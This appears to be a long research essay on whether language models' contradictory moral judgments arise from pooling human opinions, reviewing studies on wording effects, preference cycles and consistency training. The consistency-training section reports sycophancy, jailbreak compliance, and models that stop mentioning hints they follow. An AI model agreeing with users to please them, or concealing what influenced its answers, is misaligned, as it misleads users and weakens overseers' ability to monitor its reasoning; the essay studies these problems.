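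Rejecting both statements can be consistent. "He should" and "he should not" are contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. If an act is permissible but not required, both are false. The small models' figures would match the opinions of a group in which 24 percent think the act is required, 23 percent think it is forbidden, and 53 percent think it is optional and so reject both statements.

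Elkins and Chun don't think their results arose because the models considered the act permissible but not required. Human coders found only one of 198 responses that treated it that way. This is reasonable but not decisive evidence, because the format had no such option and the models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving their reasons. A model that considered an act optional might have chosen "disagree" and then defended the act, and a coder could have read that as support.

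The models' written responses after choosing are more convincing evidence. The coders found that 21 of the 66 responses from small models gave reasons that contradicted the chosen answer, compared with less than 5 percent of responses from the other models. Of the 102 responses that the proxy counted as endorsements, 39 did not support the act, and 25 of those argued against it. When a model rejects "he should not rob the store" and then explains why robbery would be wrong, the rejection doesn't seem to mean that robbery is optional.

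After the researchers adjusted the coders' results to represent all the responses, support for the act was 34 percent with the wording "should" and 26 percent with "should not". So the opinions expressed in the models' reasons changed much less than the small models' choices between "agree" and "disagree".

Random answering doesn't explain the effect either, since sensitivity to wording rose slightly when Elkins and Chun made seven of the models always give their most likely answer. They trust only the direction of this result, because it came from an earlier version of their analysis. Their measure also included two more complicated wordings that changed more than the negation.

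In Elkins and Chun's military dilemma, the small models' answers were perfectly consistent by the paper's own scoring. The models always agreed that the soldier should fire on a building and always disagreed that he should not, so their proxy endorsement of firing was 100 percent both with and without "not". Elkins and Chun instead say that the models ignored the negation.

### Could pooling still explain the flips?

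Defenders of the pooling explanation could reply that people are inconsistent too, and that even a small inconsistency can change the majority verdict when opinion is closely divided. This could explain part of the preference for inaction, which people share, but it works less well for yes/no answers. Suppose that rephrasing a question moves the share of people on one side by 4.6 points, the human gap on the Reddit dilemmas. If the shares for different dilemmas are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the majority verdict flips on 4.6 percent of dilemmas, so the model's average gap is no larger than the people's. A gap of 33.7 points would require about a third of the dilemmas to fall within a band 4.6 points wide around an even split. The smallest gap among the models, 9.8 points, would require only a tenth, which is more believable.

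The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues is a stronger objection to simple inheritance. According to Dolan, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had both the preference for inaction and the bias towards "no". The version with only pre-training had neither, and nor did a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. If the bias came from pooling the opinions in web text, it should have been there before the chatbot tuning.

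This was only one family of models, and a pre-trained model that answers more or less at random would also appear unbiased. The bias may also have come from a different group of people, the raters whose preferences guide chatbot tuning. If raters like cautious answers, a model could learn to say "no" more often, even though no rater would say "no" to both versions of a question. The model would then have pooled opinions about what makes a good answer rather than moral judgments about the dilemmas.

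Another reply is that different people use different wordings. This is most plausible for the change of narrator, since forum posts and third-person accounts are different kinds of writing. It might also explain why some models agree with both a claim and its opposite. People usually believe what they write, so a model that learned "they should" sentences from one group and "they should not" sentences from another would tend to say yes to both. But Sonnet 4.5 and the small models in the negation audit said no to both. Differences between writers also can't explain flips caused by labels or by where the instructions appear.

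A voting rule with a cutoff well above or below one half could also reject or accept both sides of a closely divided question. Huang's neutral labels test this, because the cutoff should apply whatever the labels are. Sonnet 4.5 fails the test because it stopped rejecting both sides once "yes" and "no" were gone. GPT-5.6-Luna behaved like a rule with a low cutoff under every set of labels, so it passes. But even for Luna, pooling would explain only the vote shares, not why the cutoff is so low or why it moves closer to one half when the model reasons more.

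The last reply is that evenly divided opinion makes verdicts easy to flip. There is good evidence that flips are most common where a model is undecided. van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts flipped more often on posts where a model's answers already varied between runs, and Huang found that bias was largest near the point where a model favoured neither option. Huang fits this pattern with a simple formula. A model's stance on a dilemma is a number θ between −1 and 1, and it chooses the corresponding option with probability

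1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where m is the push from the wording and s measures how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. The sign in front of m depends on which version of the question the model gets.

Suppose m and s are both 0.2. When θ is 0, the model chooses the option 73 percent of the time in one version and 27 percent in the other. When θ is 0.8, the figures are 99 and 95 percent. The push is the same in both cases, but it changes the verdict only when the model is undecided.

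If models learn vote shares, pooling could explain why a model is undecided on some questions. It doesn't explain why the wording pushes the model's answer, because consistent people would vote the same way however the question was worded. The audits also don't show that the fragile questions are the ones that divide human opinion, because they measured how undecided the models were, not how divided people were.

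Pooling might still explain the stance itself. Huang also asked the models to state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. These classifications largely agreed with the stances Huang had estimated from numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). So most of these models seem to have a fairly stable opinion on each dilemma, and much of the inconsistency arises when a researcher makes the model express that opinion through a fixed set of answers.

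The same biases can produce contradictions among three propositions. A model that tends to answer "no" may do so when asked whether it is permissible to hurt the cat, whether it is permissible to hurt the dog, and whether it is permissible to let both die. It would repeat Delphi's contradiction without having pooled anyone's opinions.

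## Tests on logically connected moral questions

Pooling one group's majority opinions can make a model contradict itself only across three or more connected questions, so the aggregation hypothesis should be tested on sets of at least three. A bias towards "no" can also produce contradictory sets, so counting them is not enough to confirm the hypothesis. If the model is pooling opinions, its probabilities should also equal the vote shares of some group of people who each answer consistently.

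Many such sets consist of comparisons. For example, "X is worse than Y", "Y is worse than Z" and "Z is worse than X" form a cycle, like the majority verdicts on the three patients.

### Which violation is worse?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing to five models and asked which in each pair was morally worse. Each description violates one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. In one group of descriptions, a boy throws rocks at cows (physical care) and a student copies a classmate's exam answers (fairness).

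The researchers used six groups of seven descriptions, from the most to the least severe. Each group makes 21 pairs, and the researchers gave each model every pair in both orders. Each model therefore produced 12 sets of 21 answers, for a total of 60 sets across the five models.

The prompt asked for only a number, "1" or "2". The researchers read the probabilities the model gave to the two numbers as its first token, rather than having it write an answer. This removed the randomness of sampling, but the models could not reason before answering. Claude is missing from the study because Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities.

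Wasson and colleagues tested every set against three models of consistent choice:

- Single ranking (the "weak utility model"): there is a ranking of the seven violations such that, for every pair, the model gives at least 50 percent to the one that ranks as worse.
- Decisive ranking (the "high certainty model"): the same, but with at least 90 percent.
- Mixture of rankings (the "general random utility model"): the probabilities equal the vote shares of some group in which each person has their own ranking. Any combination of the 5,040 possible rankings is allowed.

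The table gives the number of sets, out of 12 for each model, that passed each test.

| Model | Single ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The answers are far from random. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a single ranking in only 0.24 percent of sets. The test is also strict, because a set contains 35 triples of violations and fails if any triple forms a cycle. The paper's table of results lists 39 cycles in the 24 sets that failed, about 2 percent of the 2,100 triples in the study.

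### Could a group of voters give these answers?

The mixture test matters most for aggregation. If everyone in a group ranks the seven violations consistently, the group's vote shares fit a mixture of rankings by definition. They still fit if people make random mistakes that are equally likely on every pair, but 47 of the 60 sets did not fit.

The detailed results count even more strongly against the pooling explanation. A group's majority verdicts can form a cycle even when each member is consistent and the vote shares fit a mixture. If models' cycles came from pooling in this way, some sets would pass the mixture test and fail the single-ranking test. None of the 60 sets did, and all 24 with a cycle also failed the mixture test.

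However, a set can fail the mixture test for a trivial reason. Three vote shares around a cycle can add up to at most 200 percent, so the shares for "x is worse than y" and "y is worse than z" can add up to at most 100 points more than the share for "x is worse than z". A model that gives these three comparisons 99, 99 and 97 percent exceeds this limit by one point, even though its ranking is very clear. At least three of the eight decisive sets failed the mixture test, presumably by similarly small margins. Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed, and they give the test's tolerance as a symbol without a value. They published the probabilities, so anyone could calculate how far each set is from the nearest mixture.

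It is also unclear whose judgments the models could be pooling, since few people have written about whether throwing rocks at cows is worse than copying exam answers. A model has to work out an answer from judgments about each act or similar acts, and this experiment can't show whether it pooled those judgments.

One cycle involves a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general who says he would never buy an American product. Both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek produced this cycle with the options in both orders, so the order is unlikely to be the cause. In an earlier study, about 30 people rated each act, and on average they considered the insult the worst and the general's remark the least bad. Averages always form a ranking even when majorities do not, so these ratings can't show whether human majorities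 form a cycle too. A survey that asked the same people to make all three comparisons would show this.

### Sharpened votes or order bias

Defenders of pooling can reply that the models learned real vote shares, which tuning then sharpened until they no longer fitted any mixture of individual rankings. This can happen even when the majority views form a ranking. Suppose that 75 percent of people think x is worse than y, 75 percent think y is worse than z, and 55 percent think x is worse than z. The first two shares add up to 95 points more than the third, which is within the 100-point limit for a mixture of rankings. If tuning squares the odds, the shares become 90, 90 and 60 percent, and the excess rises to 120 points. If tuning pushes all three shares to 100 percent, the excess falls to 100 points and they fit again.

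Moderate sharpening could therefore account for many of the 23 sets that formed a single ranking but did not fit a mixture. It cannot by itself account for the 24 sets that contained cycles, because sharpening never moves a probability across 0.5. The human majorities would already have to form those cycles.

When the researchers reversed the order of each pair, the ranking or the cycles changed in 26 of 30 cases (five models and six groups of descriptions). Sharpening can't explain this either. Some of the changes were small. For example, in the most severe group, GPT-5.2 only swapped two neighbouring violations in its ranking.

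Other models almost completely reversed their rankings when the order changed. Grok judged a boy's traps for killing stray cats to be worse than a US ambassador's joke about the stupidity of Americans in one order, but judged the joke to be worse in the other. Its rankings imply that it reversed 20 of the 21 comparisons in that group, and Gemini and Llama 4 each did the same in another group. A reversal this large requires a model to answer nearly every pair with the same number in both orders, even though the number stands for a different violation in each.

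All of these upside-down rankings passed the single-ranking test, so a pass doesn't show that a model ranks moral principles. A model that always answered "1" would pass all three tests if every pair followed the order of one fixed list. Grok's three passes on the mixture test all came from the reversed order, in which it ranked physical cruelty last or second to last.

The published probabilities could separate order bias from sharpening. Suppose a model's odds for x, based on content alone, are o, and being listed first multiplies an option's odds by k. The model's odds for x are then o × k in one order and o ÷ k in the other. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives o, so the bias cancels out. Sharpening affects both orders in the same way, so it doesn't cancel out. Combining the two orders this way would give researchers 30 sets to test. If most of them fitted a mixture, order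 bias would be the likely cause of the original failures. If they still failed, sharpening would remain a possible explanation.

Showing that sharpening occurred would take more data, including independent evidence of how much the probabilities were sharpened. Flattening the probabilities until they fit a mixture would prove nothing, because any set of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 fits one when flattened close enough to 50–50. Researchers could compare an open-weight model's probabilities before and after tuning, or ask a large sample of people the same 21 questions and compare their vote shares with the model's probabilities.

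### What averaging hides

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test, while Llama 4 still had cycles. The four that passed all ranked physical care as the worst violation and loyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study.

For three of the four models, the averaged ranking matches none of the model's own 12 sets. The paper's text names these three as GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, but according to its table of rankings they are Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, since GPT-5.2 gives its averaged ranking in one group, in both orders. Gemini is the most extreme case, failing the mixture test on every set but passing it on average.

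This happens because averaging cancels out opposite answers. If every set of answers fits a mixture, their average does too, so averaging can create a fit but never destroy one. This is the reverse of a discursive dilemma, because inconsistent parts produce a consistent whole. A researcher who averages over wordings and orders before testing a model's consistency may be measuring something that no user would see.

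Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, are more favourable to aggregation. They propose that cycles in a model's choices come from several orderings, each consistent on its own, and call such a model a "parliament of thoughts". They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. One task came from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a runaway car should kill. The others were about jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

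Chawla and colleagues first tested whether each model's choices came from a single ordering plus random noise. If so, a model that usually chose x over y and y over z should choose x over z at least as often as it made the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed. The researchers then fitted mixtures of up to five orderings. In most cases these predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

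This doesn't conflict with the failures that Wasson and colleagues found, because a mixture of several orderings can predict a model's choices better than a single ordering even if no mixture fits them exactly. Chawla and colleagues collected answers under four wordings and in both orders, so a mixture may partly describe how the model reacts to different prompts.

The factual tasks are a bigger problem for the pooling interpretation, because people don't hold rival values about facts such as city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three orderings for city populations. Two of them placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while the most common one placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual results to "structured confusion", but the same explanation could apply to some of the moral results.

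One of their results on moral dilemmas fits sharpening better than plain pooling. The human answers split into three orderings, with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The most common ordering protects children and pregnant women, and the second most common protects doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B used only one ordering, which resembled the most common human one. A model that reproduced the human vote shares would also have reflected the other two orderings, which together have 41 percent of the weight.

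### Coherence and scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that models' preferences become more coherent as they become more capable. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which the model preferred. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. A single scale of value also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

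Much of the gap between this result and that of Wasson and colleagues comes from the unit of counting. They found a cycle in 24 of 60 sets, but only about 2 percent of individual triples formed cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also combined the answers from both orders before they looked for cycles. If a model always chose the first option, their method would record it as indifferent between the two.

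A low rate of cycles is compatible with pooling. When people largely agree on which outcome is better, their majority preferences form few cycles, and the preferences of a model that copied those majorities would also form few. The finding means that any contradictions from pooling must be concentrated on a few divisive comparisons.

Later work partly supports the claim. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same link between capability and coherence with new material and more models, using choices between tasks instead of stated preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices by seven recent models, and the models passed checks for cyclic preferences. However, these preferences did not work as incentives.

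Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that such tests are too easy. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote better and worse versions of each, making ladders of seven steps. They then had models compare every step with the same 30 unrelated statements. A model should choose a better version of an outcome over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version. It passed on a ladder and a statement only if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. On average, the 16 configurations passed 59.5 percent of the time. But when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time.

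Neither pooling nor sharpening predicts these failures. Suppose everyone in a group prefers the better version of an outcome to the original. Anyone who prefers the original to some statement must then also prefer the better version to that statement, so the better version can't get fewer votes than the original. Sharpening keeps the shares in the same order. If a few people disagree about which version is better, the share before sharpening can drop by at most the fraction of the group who disagree.

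But the test exaggerates some failures and misses others. A model fails a whole ladder for a drop from 50 to 48 percent at one step, but passes if it gives the same answer at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 percent with reasoning on, and its choices hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top.

The results within one family of models don't show coherence rising with size.

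| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model did best both with and without reasoning. Results from three related models can't refute a trend across 23, and Ajayi and colleagues note that companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning helped all three models, but GLM-4.5 passed less often with it (70.7 percent) than without it (79.5 percent).

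Ajayi and colleagues also found low scores on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models may be reproducing contradictions in their training text. The evidence for this is weak, since religion had only one ladder and personal freedom had three. The argument about the better version applies here too. However much people disagree about religion, their votes won't fall as an outcome improves if each person is consistent.

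### Contradictions between whole answers

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in longer written answers. They tested three fairly small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on four moral scenarios. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism, which judges them by their outcomes, and virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting. Every prompt ended with "Is this morally correct?"

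Human annotators and AI agents based on Gemini then translated the answers into modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for necessity, possibility, obligation and permission. The researchers compared each pair of the three answers in a group and counted the pairs that conflicted.

The highest reported contradiction rate, 78 percent, comes from one scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. The tables add up to 19 conflicts across all 108 pairs, or about 18 percent.

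The prompts within a group did not always contain the same question. In the scenario with the 78 percent rate, a woman with dementia asks where her dead husband is, and her child says he is at the grocery store. All three prompts include the question of whether "this" is morally correct. In one, "this" is the lie, described as a breach of the duty to tell the truth. In the other two, it is telling her the truth. Someone who approves of the lie should say yes to the first prompt and no to the others.

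Some prompts changed the facts as well. In another scenario, a manager has to divide money between busy and quiet libraries. In one utilitarian prompt, funding small rural branches would do more good than funding city ones. In another, dividing the money evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian could therefore approve of supporting the small branches in the first case but not in the second.

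The translation adds further uncertainty. In one answer, Llama wrote that the correctness of the lie depends on motives and consequences. In another, it wrote that the correctness of the decision depends on weighing honesty against harm and on the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues turned each "depends on" into "if and only if", used one symbol for correctness in both answers, and counted the pair as a conflict because the two conditions differ in meaning. But Llama's two statements can easily be true together. The researchers acknowledge that translation can lose nuance, but the main text does not report how often two annotators would translate an answer the same way.

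The number of propositions involved in these conflicts determines whether they bear on pooling. The library example needs only two, one from each answer: funding the small branches is obligatory, and giving priority to the busy branches may be permissible. If the manager can't do both, these two propositions contradict each other, which pooling doesn't predict.

Another example needs at least three. A manager has to decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken company rules. One answer says that, if the company values strict adherence to its policies, dismissal may be the only correct option. Another says that the manager must explore alternatives first. These conflict only if the company does have such values, and if following the policy rules out exploring alternatives, which neither answer says. (The paper presents this as a contradiction in Llama's answers,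 but its table records none for Llama in this case.)

In principle, then, two whole answers can contradict each other in the way pooling predicts, even if no sentence in one contradicts a sentence in the other. A program could search each pair of translated answers for minimally inconsistent sets and count the statements in each set. Without that count, and with different questions in the prompts, the contradiction rates are not evidence for or against pooling.

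### Asking for a principle, a fact and a verdict

Cycles of comparisons have the form of Condorcet's paradox. The original discursive dilemma involves a principle, a fact and a verdict on a case, and none of these studies collects all three separately from a model. Wasson and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nunes and colleagues (2024), which found that the values models reported did not predict their later judgments. Comparing values with verdicts leaves out the factual premise that connects them. A model could value the welfare of anything that suffers and still approve of killing animals for food if it denied that animals suffer in the relevant way.

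A direct test would use many triples on different topics, each like the annotators' p (animals can suffer in the way that matters morally), q (killing such beings for food is wrong) and r (killing animals for food is wrong). Researchers would ask a model the three questions in separate conversations, so that it couldn't adjust one answer to another, and record its probabilities as well as its verdicts. They would also ask it whether r is true exactly when p and q both are, and set aside the triples where it rejects this link.

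A survey would ask a large group of people the same three questions. Each person has to answer all three, since we can't tell from vote shares alone whether individuals are consistent. If models pool opinions like these, a model should accept p and q and reject r on exactly the topics where human majorities do. A model that accepts r while rejecting p or q would be evidence against pooling, because every consistent person who accepts r also accepts both premises.

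Researchers should word the question about r carefully. If a model tends to answer "yes", it will accept all three propositions, which is consistent, so the test will not detect the bias. But if the researchers ask whether killing animals for food is permissible, the same bias will make the model accept p and q and reject r, which would look exactly like a discursive dilemma. They should therefore ask about r both ways and count a dilemma only if the model rejects r both times.

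A survey can only show that a model's verdicts resemble human majorities. Researchers would have to control the training text to find out whether training makes the answer on r depend only on what people wrote about r. They could train two copies of a model on texts about an invented species, so that the model's earlier training text contained no opinions about it. Each copy would be trained on texts by a different group of 100 artificial authors.

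| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept p, q and r | 30 | 30 |
| Accept only p | 36 | 0 |
| Accept only q | 34 | 0 |
| Reject all three | 0 | 70 |
| Vote share of p | 66% | 30% |
| Vote share of q | 64% | 30% |
| Vote share of r | 30% | 30% |

Only the texts about p and q would differ between the two cases, so a model that pools judgments one proposition at a time should give r about 30 percent in both. A model that applies logic to the majority verdicts on p and q should accept r in the first case and reject it in the second. A model that multiplies the probabilities of p and q would give r about 42 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

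The experiment could also include models that reason before answering. A model might give r 30 percent when it has to answer at once, but accept r after recalling p and q and drawing the conclusion. The discursive dilemma produced by training would then appear only in quick answers.

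## What consistency training does and which procedure it resembles

Most of the 100 annotators accept p (animals can suffer in the way that matters morally) and most accept q (killing such beings for food is wrong), but most reject r (killing animals for food is wrong). A model that learned these verdicts could become consistent by changing any one of them. Developers have several methods for making a model's answers consistent, which differ in which verdict they would change.

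The table lists four kinds of method and the aggregation procedure each most resembles. The last column assumes that the model's initial confidence in each proposition equals the share of annotators who endorsed it, and that the method accounts for the link between p, q and r wherever it can. Matches that don't come from a source are argued from the definitions of the methods and procedures.

| Method | What it favours | Closest procedure | Verdicts on p, q and r |
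|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance training | The same answer to every wording | Majority voting | Accept, accept, reject |
| Constraint-based search | The set of answers that fits together at the lowest cost | Distance-based | Accept, reject, reject |
| Principle-first training | Case verdicts that follow from written principles | Premise-based | Depends on the principles |
| Self-training from strong beliefs | Conclusions drawn from the firmest beliefs | Sequential, best-supported verdict first | Accept, reject, reject |

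### The same answer to every wording

Invariance training teaches a model to ignore features of a question that shouldn't matter. Chua and colleagues introduced an influential version, bias-augmented consistency training, in 2024, to stop models from agreeing with whatever answer the user hints at. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it at Google DeepMind on newer models. The method has three steps:

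1. Ask the model a question without any hint and keep its answer.
2. Add a hint to the question, for instance that the user prefers a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to give its original answer to the question with the hint.

Let y be the model's answer to the question without the hint. Training minimises the sum of −log π(y | x) over all the other versions x of the question, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers y to x. The formula does not depend on whether y is right.

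Irpan and colleagues also trained the model's internal activations, instead of its answers, to be the same with and without the hint. The two methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, about equally well. Training on answers worked much better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one set of jailbreaks, it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of compliance from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, but the model also refused harmless requests more often.

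The gains don't always carry over to new kinds of hint. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models on one kind of hint and tested them on five others. Bias-augmented training reduced the new hints' effect on average for Llama 3.1 8B but not for GPT OSS 20B, partly because it made GPT OSS 20B much more susceptible to one of the new hints. Both models also became less likely to mention a hint when they followed it, which makes the hint's influence harder to spot.

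Imran and colleagues propose matching rates instead of whole answers. Suppose that a model picks the suggested answer 40 percent of the time with a hint and 5 percent of the time without it. Each answer to the version with the hint then gets the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where p is 0.40, p₀ is 0.05, and T is 1 if the answer follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Following the hint earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14, so the rate falls towards 5 percent. Because the reward depends only on the choice, the model remains free to mention the hint.

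These experiments used factual questions, reasoning questions and harmful requests, where one version of the prompt is clearly the clean one. But two wordings of a moral question may be equally suitable as the reference, and the choice between them can then decide the verdict. In the earlier example of the 1,000 authors, 77 percent of those who write "aid in dying" consider the practice permissible, but only 17 percent of those who write "assisted suicide" do. If a developer uses "aid in dying" as the reference, the model will learn that the practice is permissible under both names, whereas using "assisted suicide" will teach it the opposite.

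Imran and colleagues describe a way around this, called rate matching, but did not test it. A developer can pull the rates for all the wordings towards their average, which here is 47 percent, close to the 45 percent of all 1,000 authors who call the practice permissible. Symmetric rate matching could therefore undo the effect of each side using its own wording, but a model that draws its answers at random would still contradict itself about half the time when asked twice.

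Invariance training would teach a model to accept p and q and reject r in every wording, because it designates no premises and its objective never connects one proposition to another. It therefore removes conflicts between equivalent sentences, which majority pooling can't explain, but leaves the discursive dilemma unchanged. Researchers looking for contradictions caused by pooling could first train a model to ignore wording and order, and then see which contradictions among three or more propositions remain.

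### Searching for the answers that fit together

Constraint-based methods compare whole sets of answers. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early example, ConCoRD, which was designed to correct a model's answers without retraining it. In the paper's opening example, a model says that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denies that a sparrow has feet.

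ConCoRD starts with the model's probability for each possible answer. A second model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another, estimates these relations between pairs of answers. A solver then looks for the combination of answers with the highest score. In the simplest form, accepting a statement with probability p adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the score, and breaking a relation to which the second model assigns confidence c subtracts −log(1 − c).

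The penalty for overruling one of the original model's answers therefore rises with the model's confidence in that answer. In the annotators' case, the penalty is 0.58 for overruling the verdict on q, 0.66 for overruling p, and 0.85 for overruling the rejection of r. If the solver has to overrule one of them, it overrules q. The distance-based procedure also overrules q, because q won by the smallest margin, so both methods give up a principle to keep a verdict on a case.

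ConCoRD and the distance-based procedure can still disagree, because ConCoRD gives more protection to near-certain answers. Suppose that consistency requires overruling either one verdict with 95 percent support or two with 75 percent each. The distance-based procedure overrules the single verdict, because its margin is 90 points and the other two margins total 100. ConCoRD overrules the two weaker verdicts, because their combined penalty is 2.2 and the penalty for overruling the single verdict is 2.9.

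A more basic problem with applying ConCoRD to discursive dilemmas is that its relations connect only two statements at a time. The verdict r implies both p and q, but neither p nor q implies r on its own. The majority verdicts break neither of these pairwise relations, so the solver would have nothing to repair. Someone would have to add the three-way link between p, q and r by hand.

On yes/no questions about animals and other everyday things, ConCoRD raised the smaller test model's accuracy from 0.831 to 0.914 (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect) and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the estimated logical relations with a collection of known ones, consistency rose to 0.934 but accuracy fell to 0.862.

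Mitchell and colleagues noticed that their method could be too quick to reject general beliefs. A belief that implies many other statements conflicts with each one the model denies, so a few denials can be enough for the method to reject it. Suppose a model accepts a moral principle with 90 percent confidence, and the principle implies verdicts on 20 cases. The model agrees with 17 of those verdicts but gives each of the other three only a 30 percent probability. Changing the model's verdicts on those three cases carries a total penalty of 2.5, while dropping the principle carries a penalty of 2.2, so the method drops the principle. With only two exceptions, the penalty for changing the verdicts would be 1.7, and the method would keep the principle.

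To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues added a bonus for accepting both a belief and what it implies. If the second model is 90 percent confident in each implication, the bonus raises the penalty for dropping the principle in this example from 2.2 to more than 25, so the procedure changes the three case verdicts instead. They report that the correction consistently improved results. For moral questions, a technical adjustment like this could determine whether principles or cases take priority.

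### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a similar search to create training data. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, takes a set of unlabelled statements and looks for the true/false labels with the highest score:

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictory pairs).

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. For each statement, the algorithm takes the log probability the model gives to its label after seeing the rest, then adds these up. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

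The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and resolves any contradictory pairs. It keeps the change if the score improves, and sometimes when it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck early. Developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. With Llama 3 models, this worked nearly as well as training on correct labels, reaching 90.9 percent accuracy on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0 percent. The method failed completely when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because that rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems.

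In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied the algorithm to moral questions with four open-weight models. On a sample of 2,024 judgments from Delphi's training data, its labels matched the human ones at least 81 percent of the time for every model. On ETHICS, another moral benchmark, Mistral 7B's agreement rose from 67 to 96 percent on everyday moral judgments, but only from 49 to 60 percent on comparisons of how pleasant two experiences are.

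These figures measure agreement with human raters, so we can't infer from them what the algorithm does when the majority view is inconsistent. ETHICS is especially unlikely to contain such cases because it excludes items on which raters disagreed. If the same consistent raters judge three propositions and at least four in five accept each one, total support is at least 240 percent. The limit for an inconsistent triple is 200 percent, so a discursive dilemma is impossible.

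The algorithm's explicit logical checks also cover only pairs, so they would miss a dilemma, and only mutual predictability could repair it. Suppose a model has learned which opinions go together among the annotators. Everyone who accepts q and rejects r also rejects p, so the majority verdicts get the worst possible score. The three positions that annotators hold (accept everything, accept only p, accept only q) get the best possible score, because in each of them any two verdicts perfectly predict the third. On these three propositions alone, the algorithm would therefore rule out the dilemma but not choose among the three positions. The other statements in the dataset, or chance, would have to break the tie.

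A related objective does make a choice. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as the joint probability of all the answers, which is the probability of one answer multiplied by the probability of another given the first, and so on. For the annotators, this is the share of people who hold each complete position, so the most coherent position is "accept only p", with 36 percent. As long as everyone holds one of these three positions, the distance-based procedure also selects the most common one.

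All this assumes that the model has learned how the propositions are logically connected, because a coherence search can't add connections that the model hasn't learned. If it had learned only three separate vote shares, the most probable combination would be the majority verdict on each proposition, with probability 0.66 × 0.64 × 0.70, which is the original contradiction.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of methods, the best accuracy guarantee comes from measuring coherence using a model that closely approximates the process that produced the correct answers. This makes sense for arithmetic, but on moral questions a model trained on web text approximates the process that produces people's opinions, so the theorem gives little reason to think that the most coherent answers are true.

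### Starting from written principles

Other methods start with written principles. The best-known are Anthropic's constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. Wen and colleagues describe how their algorithm could support the constitutional approach. For each principle, a model labels which of two responses follows it better. These labels train a reward model to score new responses, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

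This is closer to a premise-based procedure than anything above, because the principle stays fixed and the case verdicts have to conform to it. If the principle is q and the model accepts p, the model should learn to accept r, even though 70 of the 100 annotators reject r.

The resemblance is incomplete, because in a premise-based procedure the group votes on the premises, whereas here a developer usually chooses them. A developer who rejected q would get the opposite verdict on r from the same annotators. A constitution also rarely settles the factual premises. The model's answer to whether animals can suffer in the way that matters would still depend on what it learned from its training text, so the verdict on r would combine a developer's principle with the pooled opinions of many writers.

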